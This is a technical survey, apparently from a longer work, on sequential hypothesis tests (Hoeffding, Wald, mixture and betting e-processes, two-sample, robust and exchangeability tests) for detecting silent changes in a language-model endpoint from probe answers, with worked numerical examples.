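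The same score also arises from a mixture. Instead of guessing Q, the monitor averages the likelihood ratios for all possible values of Q. With equal weights, this average equals the plug-in score above after every answer. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops the method for any number of symbols, using a Dirichlet distribution for the weights. It is intended for online experiments, where a randomiser is supposed to assign visitors to groups with stated probabilities and engineers want to notice quickly if it does not. P is known in that setting because somebody chose it. In one simulated stream, the true probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the null hypothesis was 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level after 144 observations. A one-sided Wald test given the true probabilities would need about 130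 on average.

Lindon and Malek also prove that, for every Q other than P, the logarithm of the mixture score, divided by n, converges to D(Q||P). So after any change, however small, the score grows without limit and is certain to cross the threshold eventually. The test therefore has power one against every alternative, which Hoeffding's test with a fixed threshold cannot achieve.

Not knowing Q costs time, though usually not much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, give a short proof that no power-one test can stop sooner on average than

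ln(1/α) / D(Q||P)

Each answer supplies D(Q||P) nats on average. A test that is certain to raise an alarm under Q, and does so with probability at most α under P, needs at least ln(1/α) nats on average, however it uses the answers. It therefore needs at least ln(1/α)/D(Q||P) answers on average. The table compares this bound, at α = 1 percent, with the number of answers after which the average logarithm of the mixture score reaches ln 100 = 4.605. The table assumes the test starts at the moment of the change.

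| Rate of "yes" after the change | Divergence from P, in nats | Lower bound, in answers | Even mixture, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1163 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.0872 | 53 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 0.0226 | 204 | 299 |
| 0.31 | 0.00024 | 19,500 | 39,000 |

A test designed for 0.5 would probably never detect the drop to 0.1, but the mixture detects it after 55 answers. The mixture adds a penalty of about half the logarithm of n, which matters little for large changes but doubles the wait for the smallest one in the table. At one probe an hour, 39,000 answers would take more than four years.

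When a change is small, a test that must work for every Q unavoidably needs more answers than one designed for a known Q. Agrawal and colleagues show that if α stays fixed while Q approaches P, the average number of answers must grow at least as fast as (1/D) × ln ln(1/D), where D is D(Q||P), for nearly all the alternatives along the way. A monitor who knew Q would avoid the ln ln(1/D) factor. R. H. Farrell proved the first result of this kind in 1964. For normally distributed data, Robbins and Siegmund built a mixture in 1974 whose average number of answers grows no faster than (1/D) × ln ln(1/D), because it weights the alternatives better than an even spread does.

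The mixture also works for monitoring indefinitely. Lorden's construction starts a new copy of a one-sided test at every answer and needs only a bound on each copy's false alarms under P. With a threshold of ln 10,000, a monitor who knows only P still averages at least 10,000 answers between false alarms. Detecting a move to 0.5 takes about 125 answers, compared with 106 for CUSUM when Q is known, a difference of less than a day with hourly probes.

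### A universal stopping rule, and the missing all-clear

Wald's original test could also end with a verdict of "no change". Nitinawarat and Veeravalli tried to keep this second verdict while knowing only P. Their problem was a search for a target hidden in one of several places, where the searcher knows what an empty place looks like but not what the target looks like. At each place the searcher runs a sequential form of Hoeffding's test, which reports a target, or in the present case a change, at the first n for which

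n × D(p̂||P) > ln a + n^(2/3) + k ln(n+1)

If this has not happened after a × (ln a)^ρ answers, for a chosen ρ greater than 1, the test stops and reports no change.

Their lemma bounds the false-alarm probability by 1/a. The proof uses the counting bound behind Sanov's theorem. Under this bound, the probability that D(p̂||P) reaches any level ε on an unchanged model is at most (n+1)^k × exp(−nε). The term k ln(n+1) in the rule cancels the factor (n+1)^k, which leaves a probability of at most exp(−n^(2/3))/a at each n. These bounds sum to about 0.97/a over all n ≥ 1. The lemma also shows that, as a grows, the average time to detect a change approaches ln a / D(Q||P) for every Q, and the test requires no knowledge of Q.

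The running example, with a = 100, is far from that limit. The evidence overtakes the right-hand side only after about 2,100 answers, forty times the lower bound. With ρ = 1.1, the test would have stopped and reported "no change" after 536. This is consistent with the lemma, because its bound on misses applies only when a is large enough for the particular P and Q. Most of the delay comes from the term n^(2/3), which the proof does not need. Replacing it with ln(n(n+1)) gives the same false-alarm bound, since the terms 1/(n(n+1)) add up to 1. It also brings the crossing down to about 320 answers. Even so, a monitor who only wants an alarm would do better with the mixture.

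Neither method can conclude that the model is unchanged as quickly as Wald's test. With both error rates at 1 percent, Wald's test needs an average of about 55 answers to rule out a move to 0.5, about 19,000 to rule out a move to 0.31, and about 1.9 million to rule out a move to 0.301. If Q may be any distribution other than P, it may be even closer to P, so no finite number of answers can rule out every possible change. But if the model has changed a lot, strong evidence accumulates quickly, and the monitor can raise an alarm even if nobody specified the size of the change in advance.

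This is why Hoeffding's result has no full sequential counterpart. In a fixed-size test, not knowing Q doesn't worsen the error exponents, but in a sequential test, a monitor who knows only P cannot achieve both of Wald's exponents at once. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022) bound the loss when the tester can draw labelled answers from Q as well as answers from the endpoint. By their bound, a universal test that keeps Wald's miss exponent of 0.0823 in the running example can have a false-alarm exponent of at most 0.079 with ten labelled answers for each answer under test, compared with Wald's 0.0872. The limit falls to 0.043 with one labelled answer for each answer under test, and to zero with none.

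Nitinawarat and Veeravalli conclude that knowing the target's distribution helps only in establishing that the target is missing. *Universal Sequential Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (2014) reports the same asymmetry in the related problem of finding which of several data streams behaves differently from the rest. Its universal test's error probability falls exponentially when an odd stream exists, but when none exists it goes to zero with no guaranteed exponential rate.

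This is a small loss for a monitor who intends to keep watching, because they never need to declare the model unchanged. A regulator who wants a certificate that it is unchanged will probably have to accept a statement about the size of any change instead. Lindon and Malek's method provides such a statement by listing, at each moment, every rate that the mixture test would not yet have rejected as the null hypothesis. If the rate has been constant, then with probability at least 1 − α the true rate is on every one of these lists. After 10,000 answers of which 30 percent were "yes", the list for α = 0.01 would run from about 0.28 to 0.32.

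### The cost of a large vocabulary

A yes-or-no probe has only two symbols. Suppose a monitor instead applied Nitinawarat and Veeravalli's rule to the first token of each answer, with a vocabulary of k = 100,000 tokens and a million answers collected. The penalty would be

k ln(n+1) = 100,000 × 13.8 ≈ 1.4 million nats

A change would have to supply about 1.4 nats per answer to overcome the penalty, sixteen times the 0.0872 nats supplied by the move from 0.3 to 0.5. That smaller change would set off the alarm after about 20 million answers, or some 2,300 years of hourly probes. With two symbols, the penalty after a million answers is only 28 nats.

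This is partly a weakness of the particular rule. When n is far larger than k, the penalty of the even mixture is about (k−1)/2 × ln n, roughly half as much. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the money near P when the monitor expects small departures, which lowers the penalty for detecting those and raises it for others. But any test that covers every possible change to 100,000 probabilities has to divide its money among a vast number of alternatives, most of which will never occur.

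*Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) proves that if the null hypothesis is a weakly compact set of distributions, a power-one test exists against every distribution outside the set, including those arbitrarily close to it. This covers any single known distribution P on the real line. A monitor can therefore in principle detect any change in the distribution of a numerical measurement, even one with infinitely many possible values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the alarm will come within a useful time.

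In practice a monitor first has to reduce the number of output categories, most simply by merging tokens into a few groups, such as "yes", "no" and everything else. Unnikrishnan and colleagues show that the variance of Hoeffding's statistic then depends on the number of groups instead of the number of tokens. It is about 1 for three groups, compared with 50,000 for 100,000 tokens. They also propose the more flexible mismatched test, which replaces the full divergence with the part that a chosen set of d features can express. If those features can reproduce the logarithm of Q/P, the reduction loses none of the divergence, and the variance is proportional to d instead of the vocabulary size. *Feature Extraction for Universal Hypothesis Testing via Rank-constrained Optimization* (2010) calls the choice of features critical, since it determines how much of the divergence between Q and P is kept.

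Another option is to reduce each answer to one number, such as its length or the logprob of its first token. If the number varies continuously, Hoeffding's test fails. The empirical distribution puts all its weight on points to which P gives probability zero, so the divergence is infinite even when nothing has changed. Yang and Chen (2017), in *Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions*, avoid this by using the smallest divergence to any distribution within a small Lévy distance of P. The Lévy metric compares cumulative distribution curves and allows small horizontal and vertical shifts between them. Their test is optimal in the same sense as Hoeffding's, but it treats any distribution within that distance of P as unchanged. A monitor can also sort the numbers into a few bins, or use a test designed for continuous data. *Anytime-valid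 goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) constructs e-processes for a stream of single numbers whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known and continuous, and its bound on false alarms holds at any stopping time.

Every reduction discards information, so it can lower the divergence between Q and P or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time, "no" 50 percent and "unsure" 20 percent, and an update swaps the last two figures. The divergence is 0.275 nats, three times that of the running example, and a monitor who knew which change to look for could detect it in about 17 answers. A monitor who had merged "no" with "unsure" would see "yes" 30 percent of the time both before and after the update. The divergence between the merged distributions is zero, so no test on the merged answers can do better than chance, however many answers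 it uses.

The monitor has to choose the reduction without knowing Q, so it has to guess which changes are likely or would matter. It can revise that guess by using all the earlier answers to choose the grouping for the next one, and the false-alarm bound still holds for the same reason that it holds with a plug-in estimate of Q. Choosing a grouping because it makes the answers already scored look unusual would break the bound, because the gambler would again be setting the odds after seeing the result.

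## When the reference is known only from a finite sample

Hoeffding's test and the mixture test both need the exact reference distribution P. Someone monitoring a closed model from outside has, at best, a baseline sample from P. A common mistake is to estimate P once from that sample and then treat the estimate as exact, which invalidates the false-alarm guarantee.

### An estimate treated as the truth

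Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time and the monitor collects 100 baseline answers. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and about one in three such baselines is off by five points or more. If this baseline contains 35 "yes" answers, the monitor records 0.35 and starts the mixture test, a power-one test, against that value.

The test responds to any rate other than 0.35, and the model's true rate is 0.30, so each answer adds an average of D(0.30||0.35) = 0.0056 nats of evidence for a change even though nothing has changed. The score passes the 1 percent threshold after about 820 answers, or about 1,340 once we include the evidence lost while the mixture learns the rate. Collecting 1,340 answers takes about eight weeks with hourly probes. The test is meant to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, but here a false alarm is certain.

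The average run length is also shorter than it should be. A threshold of ln 10,000 should give an average of at least 10,000 answers between false alarms, but the actual average is roughly 2,200.

A larger baseline slows the buildup of false evidence, but the buildup stops only if the estimate happens to be exactly right. For a yes-or-no probe with m baseline answers, the false evidence averages about 1/(2m) nats per answer, so doubling the baseline roughly halves it. With k possible answers, the average is about (k−1)/(2m), so a probe with 20 possible answers needs a baseline nineteen times as large as a yes-or-no probe does to keep the same average. If an answer is missing from the baseline, the raw estimate gives it probability zero, and its first appearance sets off an alarm.

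Fixed-size tests tolerate a small error in the recorded rate, because the true rate stays inside the accepted range. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that a likelihood-ratio test that uses the wrong distributions loses this tolerance when an unchanged model's average score lies above the test's threshold. The false-alarm exponent is then zero. Hoeffding's test behaves similarly. With η = 0.02 and a recorded rate of 0.35, it accepts shares of "yes" between 0.257 and 0.447. The true rate of 0.30 is inside that range, but the false-alarm exponent falls from 0.02 to 0.0045. With a recorded rate of 0.40, the true rate is outside the range, and larger samples make a false alarm more likely. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also found that the tests are more sensitive to wrong distributions than to an adversary who tampers with the observations.

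### Comparing two samples directly

The remedy is to treat the baseline as data with its own random error. Jacob Ziv proposed a test of this kind in 1988, and Michael Gutman proved its optimality in 1989. The monitor compares the baseline shares p̂_B and the new shares p̂ with the pooled shares m̂ of all the answers together, and reports a change if

r × D(p̂_B||m̂) + D(p̂||m̂) > λ₀

where r is the number of baseline answers per tested answer and λ₀ is a fixed threshold. The left-hand side is a weighted form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Multiplied by the number of tested answers, it gives the evidence, in nats, that two separate rates explain the data better than one common rate.

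In the example, the baseline has 35 "yes" answers out of 100. If the next 100 answers contain 30 "yes" answers, the evidence of a change is 0.29 nats. If the share then stays at 30 percent, the total evidence never exceeds 0.58 nats, because a true rate of 30 percent could easily produce 35 out of 100 in the baseline. The test with the frozen estimate would reach 56 nats after 10,000 answers.

Li and Wang recount that Ziv required a false-alarm exponent of at least λ₀ whatever the underlying distributions are, and that Gutman showed the test has the best possible miss exponent under that requirement. That exponent depends heavily on r. The table gives the miss exponent of Gutman's test for a change from 0.3 to 0.5 when λ₀ = 0.02. The last column gives an upper bound for sequential tests.

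| Baseline answers per tested answer, r | Miss exponent, Gutman's test | Rényi term, sequential tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| P known | 0.023 | 0.082 |

With ten baseline answers for every tested one, the monitor loses less than a fifth of the exponent available to someone who knows P, but it loses more than four-fifths when the numbers are equal. At r = 0.1, the divergence between the two true distributions is 0.0075 in Gutman's measure, which is below the threshold. The test therefore usually misses the change, however much data the monitor collects at that ratio.

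### What sequential sampling adds

Li and Wang ask how much of the benefit of Wald's test survives when the tester knows neither P nor Q and has only labelled samples from each. They impose two universality constraints, which must hold for every pair of different distributions that give each possible answer at least some minimum probability:

- The test uses at most n answers on average, whether or not the model has changed.
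- The false-alarm exponent is at least λ(P,Q), a requirement that the designer fixes in advance for every pair. It may be a constant, as in Ziv's and Gutman's work, or it may be smaller for pairs that are hard to tell apart.

The constraints prevent a test from performing well on one pair of distributions by performing badly on another. The average length of some earlier sequential tests depended on the unknown P and Q, which made a fair comparison with Gutman's test impossible.

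Under these constraints, the best miss exponent is the smallest of several terms. The leading one is a Rényi divergence of order r/(1+r):

min over V of [ r × D(V||P) + D(V||Q) ] = −(1+r) × ln Σ P(x)^(r/(1+r)) × Q(x)^(1/(1+r))

This term measures how unlikely it is that the baseline and the tested answers both look as if they came from the same distribution V. At r = 1, the most likely way for this to happen is with V giving "yes" a probability of 0.396, so the baseline shows too many "yes" answers and the tested sample too few. At r = 10, the larger baseline is less likely to deviate that far, and the probability under V is 0.316. As r grows, the term approaches D(P||Q) = 0.0823, the exponent of Wald's test.

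Other terms can be smaller than the Rényi term and then determine the result. One of them, κ, reflects the false-alarm requirement. To keep the required exponent, the tester must answer "no change" even for some pairs of samples that look different. With a constant requirement of 0.02 and r = 1, κ is below 0.006 even if the tester has one labelled answer from Q for every tested answer, so the result is far below the Rényi term of 0.043.

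Li and Wang show that, under a constant requirement, κ has the same form as Gutman's exponent, except that the supply of labelled answers from Q increases one of its coefficients. The gain from sequential sampling shrinks to zero as that supply does. This matches the earlier result for known P, where a sequential test also needed samples from Q to improve both error exponents at once. A monitor waiting for an unknown change has no labelled answers from Q, so the middle column of the table is the realistic one.

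Li and Wang's test takes n − 1 answers and makes its decision then if they closely match one of the two labelled samples. Otherwise, it continues to n² answers. For n = 1,000 that means a million, but this happens so rarely that the average number of answers is at most n. Li and Wang acknowledge that the test is difficult to compute and has no guarantee for small samples. Its value here is in showing what is possible in the limit of large samples.

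### A stored baseline and a running copy

Li and Wang distinguish between a baseline of fixed length and one that grows during the test. A monitor of a closed model such as GPT or Claude has a fixed baseline, because once the model may have changed, nobody outside the company can be certain that new answers come from P. The ratio r of stored to tested answers therefore falls as monitoring continues. With 1,000 stored answers, r is 10 after 100 tested answers, 1 after 1,000 and 0.1 after 10,000.

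A monitor of an open-weight model can run a local copy and sample it alongside the endpoint, holding r, the number of reference samples per probe, at a chosen value. If local answers are cheap, drawing ten for each paid probe keeps r at 10 indefinitely.

For a stored baseline, the best exponent can also depend on a term μ, which covers the case where the baseline is misleading and no number of new answers can correct it. Under a constant false-alarm requirement, μ is never smaller than κ, so a stored baseline is as good as a growing one with the same r. This doesn't always hold when the requirement varies with the distributions. At the strictest requirement that still lets both errors vanish exponentially, a stored baseline is as good as a growing one for every pair only if r times the number of labelled Q answers per tested answer is at least 1. With r = 10, the tester needs at least one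 labelled Q answer for every ten tested answers.

A finite baseline also limits which changes a test can detect, whatever its error level. Suppose 30 percent of the baseline answers are "yes" and the endpoint now answers "yes" half the time. The model may have changed, or its rate may always have been 0.5 and the baseline sample was low by chance. More new answers can confirm the current rate of 0.5 but can't further help distinguish these explanations. The m baseline answers supply at most m × D(P||Q) nats of evidence on average, or 0.0823m here. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm level that is certain to detect this change therefore needs at least 56 baseline answers. For a change from 0.30 to 0.31, it needs about 19,600. No finite baseline gives a power-one test against every possible change, whereas the mixture gives such a test when P is known.

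### Betting on the difference between two streams

A running copy makes a much simpler sequential test possible. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, take one answer from each source at every step. Call the copy's answer X_t and the endpoint's answer Y_t. The gambler chooses a function g_t that gives every possible answer a value between −1/2 and 1/2, and a stake λ_t between −1 and 1, using only earlier pairs. The gambler's money then becomes

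K_t = K_(t−1) × [ 1 + λ_t × ( g_t(Y_t) − g_t(X_t) ) ]

If the endpoint serves the same model as the copy, X_t and Y_t have the same distribution P, so the expected value of g_t(Y_t) − g_t(X_t) is zero whatever P is. The bet is therefore fair even if the gambler doesn't know P, which the earlier tests needed to calculate fair odds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

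For the yes-or-no probe, let g be 1/2 for "yes" and −1/2 for "no". The gambler's money then changes only when the two answers disagree. Without a change in the endpoint, "endpoint yes, copy no" and its reverse each have probability 0.21. If the endpoint's probability of "yes" moves to 0.5, these probabilities become 0.35 and 0.15. The monitor can therefore ignore the pairs that agree and test whether the endpoint gives the "yes" in half of the disagreements. Without a change, that rate is one half even though P is unknown, so the mixture from the previous section applies unchanged.

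With the best stake, 0.4, the money grows by 0.0411 nats per pair on average, so an alarm takes about 112 pairs. No test that is valid for every P can average fewer than 110 pairs, because it must also be valid when both sources answer "yes" 40 percent of the time, and a pair supplies only 0.0420 nats of evidence against that possibility. The mixture, which isn't given the best stake in advance, needs about 150 pairs, compared with 69 answers when P is known.

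The monitor can use fewer paid probes by comparing each endpoint answer with the average of several local ones, and the bet stays fair. With ten local answers per probe, the lower limit falls from 110 endpoint answers to 59. The limit for a known P is 53, so not knowing P exactly raises the limit only slightly when local answers are easy to generate.

For longer answers, a monitor would need to choose a more informative g. Shekhar and Ramdas use a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two observations. Their g_t gives a high value to an answer that resembles the endpoint's past answers more than the copy's. The average difference it can reveal is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The test then has power one against any change, and the monitor does not have to sort answers into categories first.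 Unlike the fixed-size kernel test, it also does not need to reshuffle the data repeatedly to set its threshold. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) develops the betting approach using a predictor of which source an observation came from.

Shekhar and Ramdas extend their method to distributions that vary over time. The bet remains fair if the two answers in each pair have the same distribution, even if that distribution changes from one pair to the next. A monitor could therefore change the prompt at every step, as long as the copy and the endpoint receive the same prompt. That would make it harder for a provider to recognise the probe and treat it specially.

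The method suits a stored baseline less well, because each step uses up one baseline answer. A baseline of 200 answers provides about 200 pairs, which is usually enough to detect a move to 0.5, but detecting a move to 0.4 takes about 610 pairs. Resampling the stored answers does not help, because their proportions never change and the monitor would again be testing against a fixed estimate.

### Training a classifier on stored answers

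Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, assume that the tester has stored samples from the old distribution and from one or more candidates for the new one. The tester trains a classifier on these samples and then applies it to each new observation, which reduces even a long text to a single label.

At each step the test finds the label that has been most common so far. If it is a "new" label, the test bets that the next observation will get that label rather than "old". The guarantee depends on separability, which requires the classifier to give observations from each distribution their correct label more often than any other. Under this condition, "old" is the most likely label if the model has not changed, so the bet loses money on average. Ville's inequality still applies, because it also covers games that are worse than fair. After a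 change to one of the candidates, that candidate's label becomes the most likely and the money grows.

A single answer to the running example's probe does not meet this condition, because a classifier that labels "yes" as new and "no" as old would be right about the new model exactly half the time. Suppose the monitor instead groups the answers in fours and labels a group "new" if it contains at least two "yes" answers. It then labels 35 percent of the old model's groups and 69 percent of the new model's groups "new", so the classifier is separable. With the best stake, detection takes about 64 groups, or 256 answers, compared with 53 answers for a test designed with both distributions known.

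In return, the monitor no longer needs an accurate P. The false-alarm bound holds as long as the classifier labels the unchanged model "new" no more than half the time. This is true for any "yes" rate up to just over 38 percent, so a baseline error of five percentage points would not break the bound. The monitor must still establish from a finite sample that the classifier meets this condition, but the guarantee then lasts indefinitely, whereas the damage from a frozen estimate of P grows with every answer.

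Hsu and Shekhar show that the average time to an alarm grows at most in proportion to ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is the difference, after the change, between the probability that the classifier gives the correct label and the probability that it answers "old". They also derive a minimum training sample for tests that remain valid when the old and new distributions are swapped. At the 1 percent level, the running example needs at least 28 answers from each distribution, but that may not be enough, because the sufficient number depends on how complex the classifier is. The classifier also tolerates live data that differ from the training data, provided the difference, measured on its labels, is small compared with the square of its margin.

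For continuous monitoring, they turn the test into a change detector by Lorden's construction, with an average run length of at least 1/α.

In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds, then showed it birds while testing the null hypothesis that the images were aeroplanes. Across 300 trials at each of ten false-alarm levels, the average time to an alarm followed the predicted curve. They had scaled the curve to fit the results, so the experiment supports its shape but provides little evidence about the size of the delay. They did not measure false alarms because earlier experiments had already shown that tests by betting keep to their stated false-alarm level.

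The main obstacle to monitoring a language model this way is the need for samples of the new distribution. If the weights are open, the monitor can make quantized or fine-tuned versions and train on their answers. If the model is closed, the monitor would have to guess at candidates, such as the provider's cheaper models. A wrong guess may cause the test to miss the change, but it does not weaken the false-alarm bound, which depends only on the labels that the old model receives.

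### A reference that lies within a band

A monitor can also use the baseline to set limits on P and control the false-alarm risk for every distribution within them. Suppose 60 of 200 baseline answers are "yes" and the monitor accepts a total false-alarm risk of 1 percent. It can allot 0.5 percent to the risk that the true rate lies outside the limits, which gives a range of about 0.21 to 0.39, and 0.5 percent to the test. To detect a move to 0.5, the monitor runs a one-sided Wald test against 0.39, the end of the range nearest 0.5. If the true reference rate is lower than 0.39, the expected likelihood ratio is below 1, so the false-alarm bound holds throughout the range.

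The test needs about 220 answers on average, four times as many as when P is known. With 2,000 baseline answers, the upper edge of the band falls to about 0.33 and the average number of answers needed falls to about 85. The test cannot detect any change that stays inside the band.

The edge of the band is the least favourable reference, the one hardest to distinguish from 0.5. Robust testing uses the same idea. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, assumed that the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of one of two idealised distributions. For two kinds of neighbourhood, he found that the test with the best worst-case performance is a likelihood-ratio test that limits how much any single observation can contribute. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* extends the result to densities that lie anywhere between given lower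 and upper curves, which is the general form of the band above.

Limiting each factor in the likelihood ratio matters when an answer can be very rare. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the monitor's estimate and 1 in 100 under the suspected new model. A single appearance multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100, which is enough to trigger an alarm set at the 1 percent level. If the unchanged model actually produces that token once in a thousand answers, hourly probes will trigger a false alarm within a few weeks, unless other answers have already pushed the score well below zero. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) points out that Wald's test is not robust because one extreme factor can dominate the whole product. With a limit on each factor, the test would need several such answers before it reported a change.

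Quang's *Robust Sequential Testing* proves that Wald's test, using Huber's least favourable pair, is nearly optimal in the worst case as the two hypotheses approach each other and the neighbourhoods shrink at a suitable rate. The 2024 paper replaces the likelihood ratio with a running score that is a supermartingale under every distribution in the neighbourhood of P, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its present one. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of a false alarm at any stopping time, and the same scores can be used to build a change detector.

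Huber's neighbourhoods allow for contamination, where a small share ε of the observations may come from any source. On a live endpoint, these might be answers replaced by a safety filter or produced by a faulty machine. With ε = 5 percent, the rate before the change could be as high as 0.335 and the rate after it as low as 0.475. The evidence per answer against the least favourable reference then falls from 0.0872 to 0.0418 nats, so detection takes about twice as long. If ε reaches one sixth, both rates could be 0.417, and no test can guarantee to tell the two cases apart.

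A band is also useful to a monitor who can measure P very precisely. A self-hosted copy of the model may run on different hardware or inference software from the endpoint, so its answers can differ slightly even when the weights are identical. A power-one test between the two would eventually raise an alarm over that difference. The monitor can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a difference matters and building a band of that width around the copy's distribution.

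## Testing that a stream has not changed, with no reference at all

The tests so far compared an endpoint's answers with something outside the stream, such as a known distribution, a stored baseline or a running copy. A monitor who has none of these can still compare later answers with earlier ones. The null hypothesis is then that all the answers come from the same distribution, whatever it is, rather than from a particular distribution P.

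### When the order carries no information

Suppose a monitor has collected ten answers, three of them "yes". If the chance of a "yes" never changed, all 120 possible orders of those answers are equally probable, whatever that chance was. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. A change during monitoring makes some orders more probable than others. If the rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5 after the fifth answer, an order with all three "yes" answers in the second half is 12.7 times as probable as one with all three in the first half. If the only change came before the first probe, all orders are still equally probable, so the order of the answers cannot be used to detect it.

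By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone picked a rate at random once and then drew every answer independently at that rate. A test that keeps its false-alarm probability within a set level for every constant rate therefore does so for every exchangeable stream, as Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing exchangeability*.

A test can reject exchangeability even when nothing changed at a particular moment. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues tested 4,404 days of rainfall records from North London and found overwhelming evidence that the order of wet and dry days matters. Wet days tend to follow wet days, even in a stable climate. A monitor can create the same problem by alternating between two prompts, because the answers will then alternate too. Choosing the prompt at random each time avoids this, as does running a separate test for each prompt.

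### Why every fair bet on the next answer is worthless

The earlier sequential tests relied on a fair bet, but no useful bet on the next answer is fair at every rate. Suppose a gambler's money is multiplied by *a* after a "yes" and by *b* after a "no". The bet is fair at a rate of 0.3 if 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 1, and at a rate of 0.5 if 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1. Both equations hold only if *a* = *b* = 1, which means not betting. Earlier answers don't help, because any finite series of answers is possible at every rate between 0 and 1, so the next bet must still be fair at all of them. The only test martingale for a gambler who sees all the data is therefore the constant 1. If we also allow bets that lose money on average, neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1, so the money can only stay the same or fall.

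Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove this with a more general argument, which also shows why the result matters for detecting changes. If a betting strategy is fair when the rate is 0.3 and fair when it is 0.5, it is also fair on a stream that switches from 0.3 to 0.5, because the gambler faces one of those two rates at every step. A silent change is such a switch, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from it.

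The proof then allows the rate to switch at every step, with the next rate depending on the answers so far. Repeated switching can produce every possible distribution over yes-or-no sequences, including one that generates a single fixed sequence with certainty. If the gambler's money cannot grow on average under that distribution, it cannot grow on that sequence. The same holds for every other sequence, so the money never grows.

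Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways around the obstacle in their survey of game-theoretic statistics. The monitor can run many games at once and count only the worst result, or hide part of the data from the gambler.

### A separate gambler for every rate

Imagine one gambler for each possible rate, who bets against that rate alone. All of them use the same predictor, which forecasts the chance of a "yes" from the earlier answers. The gambler who bets against rate p multiplies their money by forecast/p after a "yes" and by (1 − forecast)/(1 − p) after a "no". The monitor's score is the money of the poorest gambler:

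E_n = (probability the predictor gave to the first n answers) / (highest probability any constant rate gives them)

If nothing has changed, one of the gamblers is betting against the true rate, and that gambler's expected money at any stopping time is at most 1. The score is the poorest gambler's money, which never exceeds that gambler's, so the expected score is also at most 1, whatever the true rate is. This makes the score an e-process, and a monitor who raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α. Statisticians call this method universal inference.

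Suppose the monitor receives six "no" answers and then a run of "yes" answers. The predictor estimates the rate of "yes" answers as (number of "yes" + 1) / (number of answers + 2), as in the plug-in test for a known P, but resets both counts to zero after the sixth answer.

| Answers so far | Predictor's probability | Best constant rate | Its probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 "no" | 0.143 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
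| 6 "no", 1 "yes" | 0.0714 | 0.14 | 0.0567 | 1.3 |
| 6 "no", 3 "yes" | 0.0357 | 0.33 | 0.00325 | 11 |
| 6 "no", 6 "yes" | 0.0204 | 0.50 | 0.000244 | 84 |
| 6 "no", 7 "yes" | 0.0179 | 0.54 | 0.000127 | 141 |

At the seventh "yes", the score passes 100, the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm level. It starts below 1 because the predictor has to learn the rate, while the best constant rate is chosen with hindsight.

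In practice, the right time to restart the predictor is unknown. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues suggest running one predictor for each of the restart times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and taking a weighted average of the resulting scores. This average is itself an e-process. The false-alarm bound also holds for any other forecasting method, even a complex machine-learning model, provided it makes each forecast before receiving the answer.

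The predictor they study most closely lets the chance of a "yes" depend on the previous answer. They designed it to find dependence between successive answers, but it can also detect a change in the rate of "yes" answers. In one simulation, that rate was 0.1 for 5,000 answers and 0.4 for the next 5,000. The score shrank roughly as 1/n during the first half, then rose above 10^20. The answers were independent, but most of the "yes" answers came in the second half, so over the whole stream about 34 percent of the answers after a "yes" were also "yes", compared with 22 percent of the answers after a "no".

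This indirect evidence is weak when the change is small. If the rate moves from 0.3 to 0.5, with equal numbers of answers before and after, the two figures are 42.5 and 38.3 percent. The predictor then gains about 0.0009 nats of evidence per answer, one twenty-fourth of what a predictor with the right rates and change time would gain. It also loses more evidence to learning when a probe has more possible answers, about ln n nats with two and 190 × ln n nats with twenty.

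### Ranking each answer among those already seen

The other way round the obstacle dates from 2003 and comes from conformal prediction, a method for attaching error guarantees to the output of any prediction algorithm. The monitor gives each answer a numerical score, for instance its length, and ranks the newest score among all those seen so far. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, turn the rank into a p-value:

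p_n = (number of scores below the newest + θ_n × number equal to it) / n

The newest score counts as equal to itself, and θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the stream is exchangeable, the newest answer is equally likely to have any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever P is.

The gambler can now bet against uniformity. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1 + ε(p − 1/2), a factor that averages 1 when p is uniform. With ε = 1 the gambler gains money when p is above 1/2, and with ε = −1 when it is below. The table shows this bet over four answers, with ε = 1, a score of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and arbitrary values of θ.

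| Answer | θ | p-value | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| no | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| yes | 0.80 | (2 + 0.80)/3 = 0.93 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| yes | 0.45 | (2 + 2 × 0.45)/4 = 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.67 |

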